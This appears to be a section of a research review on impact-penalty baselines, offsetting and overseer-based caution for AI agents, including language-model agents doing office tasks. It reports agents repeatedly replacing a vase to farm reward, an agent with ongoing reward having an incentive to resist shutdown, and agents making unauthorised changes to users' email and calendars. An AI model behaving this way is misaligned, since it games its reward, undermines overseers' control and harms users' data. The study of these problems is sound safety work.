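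In 2021, Lindner and colleagues called for a new baseline that would prevent undesirable offsetting but allow the desirable kind. They were responding to the 2020 proposal, which keeps the inaction baseline and rewards the agent in every state where the task remains done, rather than only once. In the vase example, suppose the agent earns r for each step the vase is whole. Lifting the vase and leaving it scores 20r − 16β, and putting it back scores 7r − 3β. Leaving it is better only if r is greater than β, which means the reward must exceed the penalty on every step.

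Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of the finished state. Second, many tasks have no distinct finished state. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to resist being shut down. A substitute cause avoids the first and third objections, because the original one-off reward is enough. The second still applies, because designers have no single event to suppose when a task has no clear moment of success.

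A better comparison world also does not fix a badly designed reward. Krakovna recalled that in the first version of the vase environment, the agent repeatedly put the vase on the belt and took it off to collect the reward each time. She stopped this by changing the belt so that the agent could not catch up with a vase it had put back. Comparing with a world in which a person lifts the vase would not have stopped it, because this behavior never breaks the vase.

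The stepwise baseline has another problem when a task needs continuous control. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would then not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. Lindner and colleagues note a related problem with rollouts. An agent that is about to jump cannot count on landing properly, because in the rollout it does nothing after takeoff.

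Designers could compare the agent with a car that follows the road, but Krakovna and colleagues think such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a policy that experts know to be safe, but say that writing one takes time and is not always possible. A substitute cause is defined in terms of the task, so the baseline could be a competent human driver on the same route. Spilled coffee would then count as an impact, because a competent driver rarely spills it. Designers would still need to model what that driver would do in every situation the agent might meet, which is the same difficulty Lindner and colleagues describe.

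Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise between the two inaction baselines. The agent plans a whole stretch of behaviour and compares it with doing nothing for the same stretch. This gives it a reason to close the door if the stretch includes the return to the doorway. It has no reason to reverse things it did long before. Naiff and Goel consider that kind of offsetting more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that rely on the change. Within the stretch, though, the agent could still put the vase back.

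The 2020 experiments give some support to the plain inaction baseline, though they did not test for offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for remaining able to do other tasks later in the same environment. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt in every episode, because it might later be given a task involving the sushi. With an inaction baseline, which excludes later tasks that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing, it never took the sushi. When the reward was estimated by a neural network rather than calculated exactly, the agent took the sushi 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with the inaction baseline.

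Krakovna and colleagues say that a baseline should represent what happens by default and should not depend on the task. This rule ensures that the agent is held responsible only for what it causes. A substitute-cause baseline deliberately breaks the rule, but the sushi test suggests that it can still limit the agent's responsibility in this way if the supposed event is narrow enough.

### What recent systems use as the comparison

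More recent work still uses inaction as a baseline. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, considered the same three baselines and chose stepwise inaction. They argue that a starting-state baseline would penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause, and that the ordinary inaction baseline can penalise the same action repeatedly.

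Their grid world comes from a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. Vats stand in the way, some with a person trapped inside, and the agent can smash them. The penalty uses a set of N randomly generated reward functions, each with an estimated value Q_i for taking an action in a state:

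penalty = (1/N) × Σ |min(0, Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing))|

An action therefore costs the agent something if it makes these random goals harder to achieve than doing nothing would.

In the basic environment, where an empty vat stood on the shortest path, the agent left 3.8% of vats intact without the penalty and 99.5% with it. But when the vat held a person, the penalty alone reduced the rescue rate from 98.7% to 0.3%. The unpenalised agent had been rescuing people by accident, because it broke vats to reach its goal. Under the stepwise baseline, leaving someone trapped incurs no penalty, because they would remain trapped if the agent did nothing, but breaking the vat incurs a large one. Tong and colleagues added a second term that rewards the agent for improving the other person's position, which raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

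A substitute cause could have the same effect if the designers made rescue part of the task. They would suppose that a passer-by had smashed the occupied vat and freed the person inside. The agent could then smash that vat without penalty, but not the empty ones. Tong and colleagues wanted to require less of the designers, because they were looking for an agent that would rescue people nobody had mentioned to it.

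Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a similar penalty to language-model agents. Several overseers, which may be smaller models or simple checks, each give a score q_i to every action the agent proposes. The penalty adds up the differences between those scores and the scores for a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else:

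penalty = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

After each step, the weight λ on this penalty changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the loss observed on that step (between 0 and 1), α is the loss rate the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The agent therefore becomes more cautious after violations and less cautious after a run of safe actions. Overman and Bayati tested this on a modified set of software-repair tasks and on text-based games that record ethical violations, and reported that violation rates were close to the targets.

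This method partly addresses the old problem of choosing μ. It adjusts the weight after harm occurs, so it suits frequent, small and visible violations. Because it bounds an average, a single irreversible disaster could occur without exceeding the bound.

The definition lets designers choose any available action as the baseline, so they could replace doing nothing with a solution written by a trusted person or a weaker model, which would be a simple substitute cause. But as λ rises, the agent falls back on the baseline action, so a very cautious agent would only repeat that solution, as with the random stock picker.

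In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy proposed another comparison with a person. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes it, the agent can hand any decision to a human, and the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. This sets a standard for the agent's performance but not for its side effects, so an AI could match the human's results and still cause damage that the human would have avoided, unless the measure of performance includes that damage.

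### Permission lists for language-model agents

Evaluations of language-model agents have begun to measure side effects separately from success. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, covers 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. The evaluation replays every change the agent made and counts any that are not on the list as collateral damage, apart from some routine bookkeeping.

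Across 2,211 runs by eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the agents achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. Of the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs went beyond what the user had authorised.

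The list partly replaces a comparison world. It contains the changes that an obedient assistant would have made, so the requested work doesn't count as a side effect. Suppose an agent sends the email it was asked to send, then deletes a record to restore the mailbox to its earlier state. The deletion isn't on the list, so it counts as damage, and the agent gains nothing by offsetting. But the list covers only the agent's own changes, not their consequences. If a correct reply to a customer starts a quarrel, the quarrel counts neither for nor against the agent.

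A substitute-cause version would replace the list with what other people or models did when given the same task. One of the requests is to move a review meeting with external partners to 11 am, and sending the partners unsolicited invitations counts as unauthorised. If six out of ten human assistants notified the partners when given this task, doing so would look normal by comparison. The written list is stricter and is based on what the user permitted, whereas the ten solutions show what assistants usually do. If assistants are usually careless, the comparison would excuse the same carelessness in the agent, just as comparison with a typical reactor shutdown excused a leak.

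Designers would also have to decide where to look for differences. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, used language models as judges to look for harm in the record of what an agent did and said, and in the state of the environment afterwards. On two test environments, a judge that read only the record found 53% of the confirmed harms. Combining its findings with those of a judge that read only the final state raised this to 94%. On another benchmark, the figures were 67% and 77%. A single judge that received both kinds of evidence at once missed more harms than the judge that read only the final state.

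The judges worked from a list of types of harm, which the low-impact approach tries to do without. Their results still matter for a penalty that compares whole worlds. If V_w describes only the files and accounts at the end of a task, the penalty can miss a harmful message that left no trace in them. The list of variables would have to include the messages and commands the agent sent during the task, and the substitute's solution would need a similar record for comparison.
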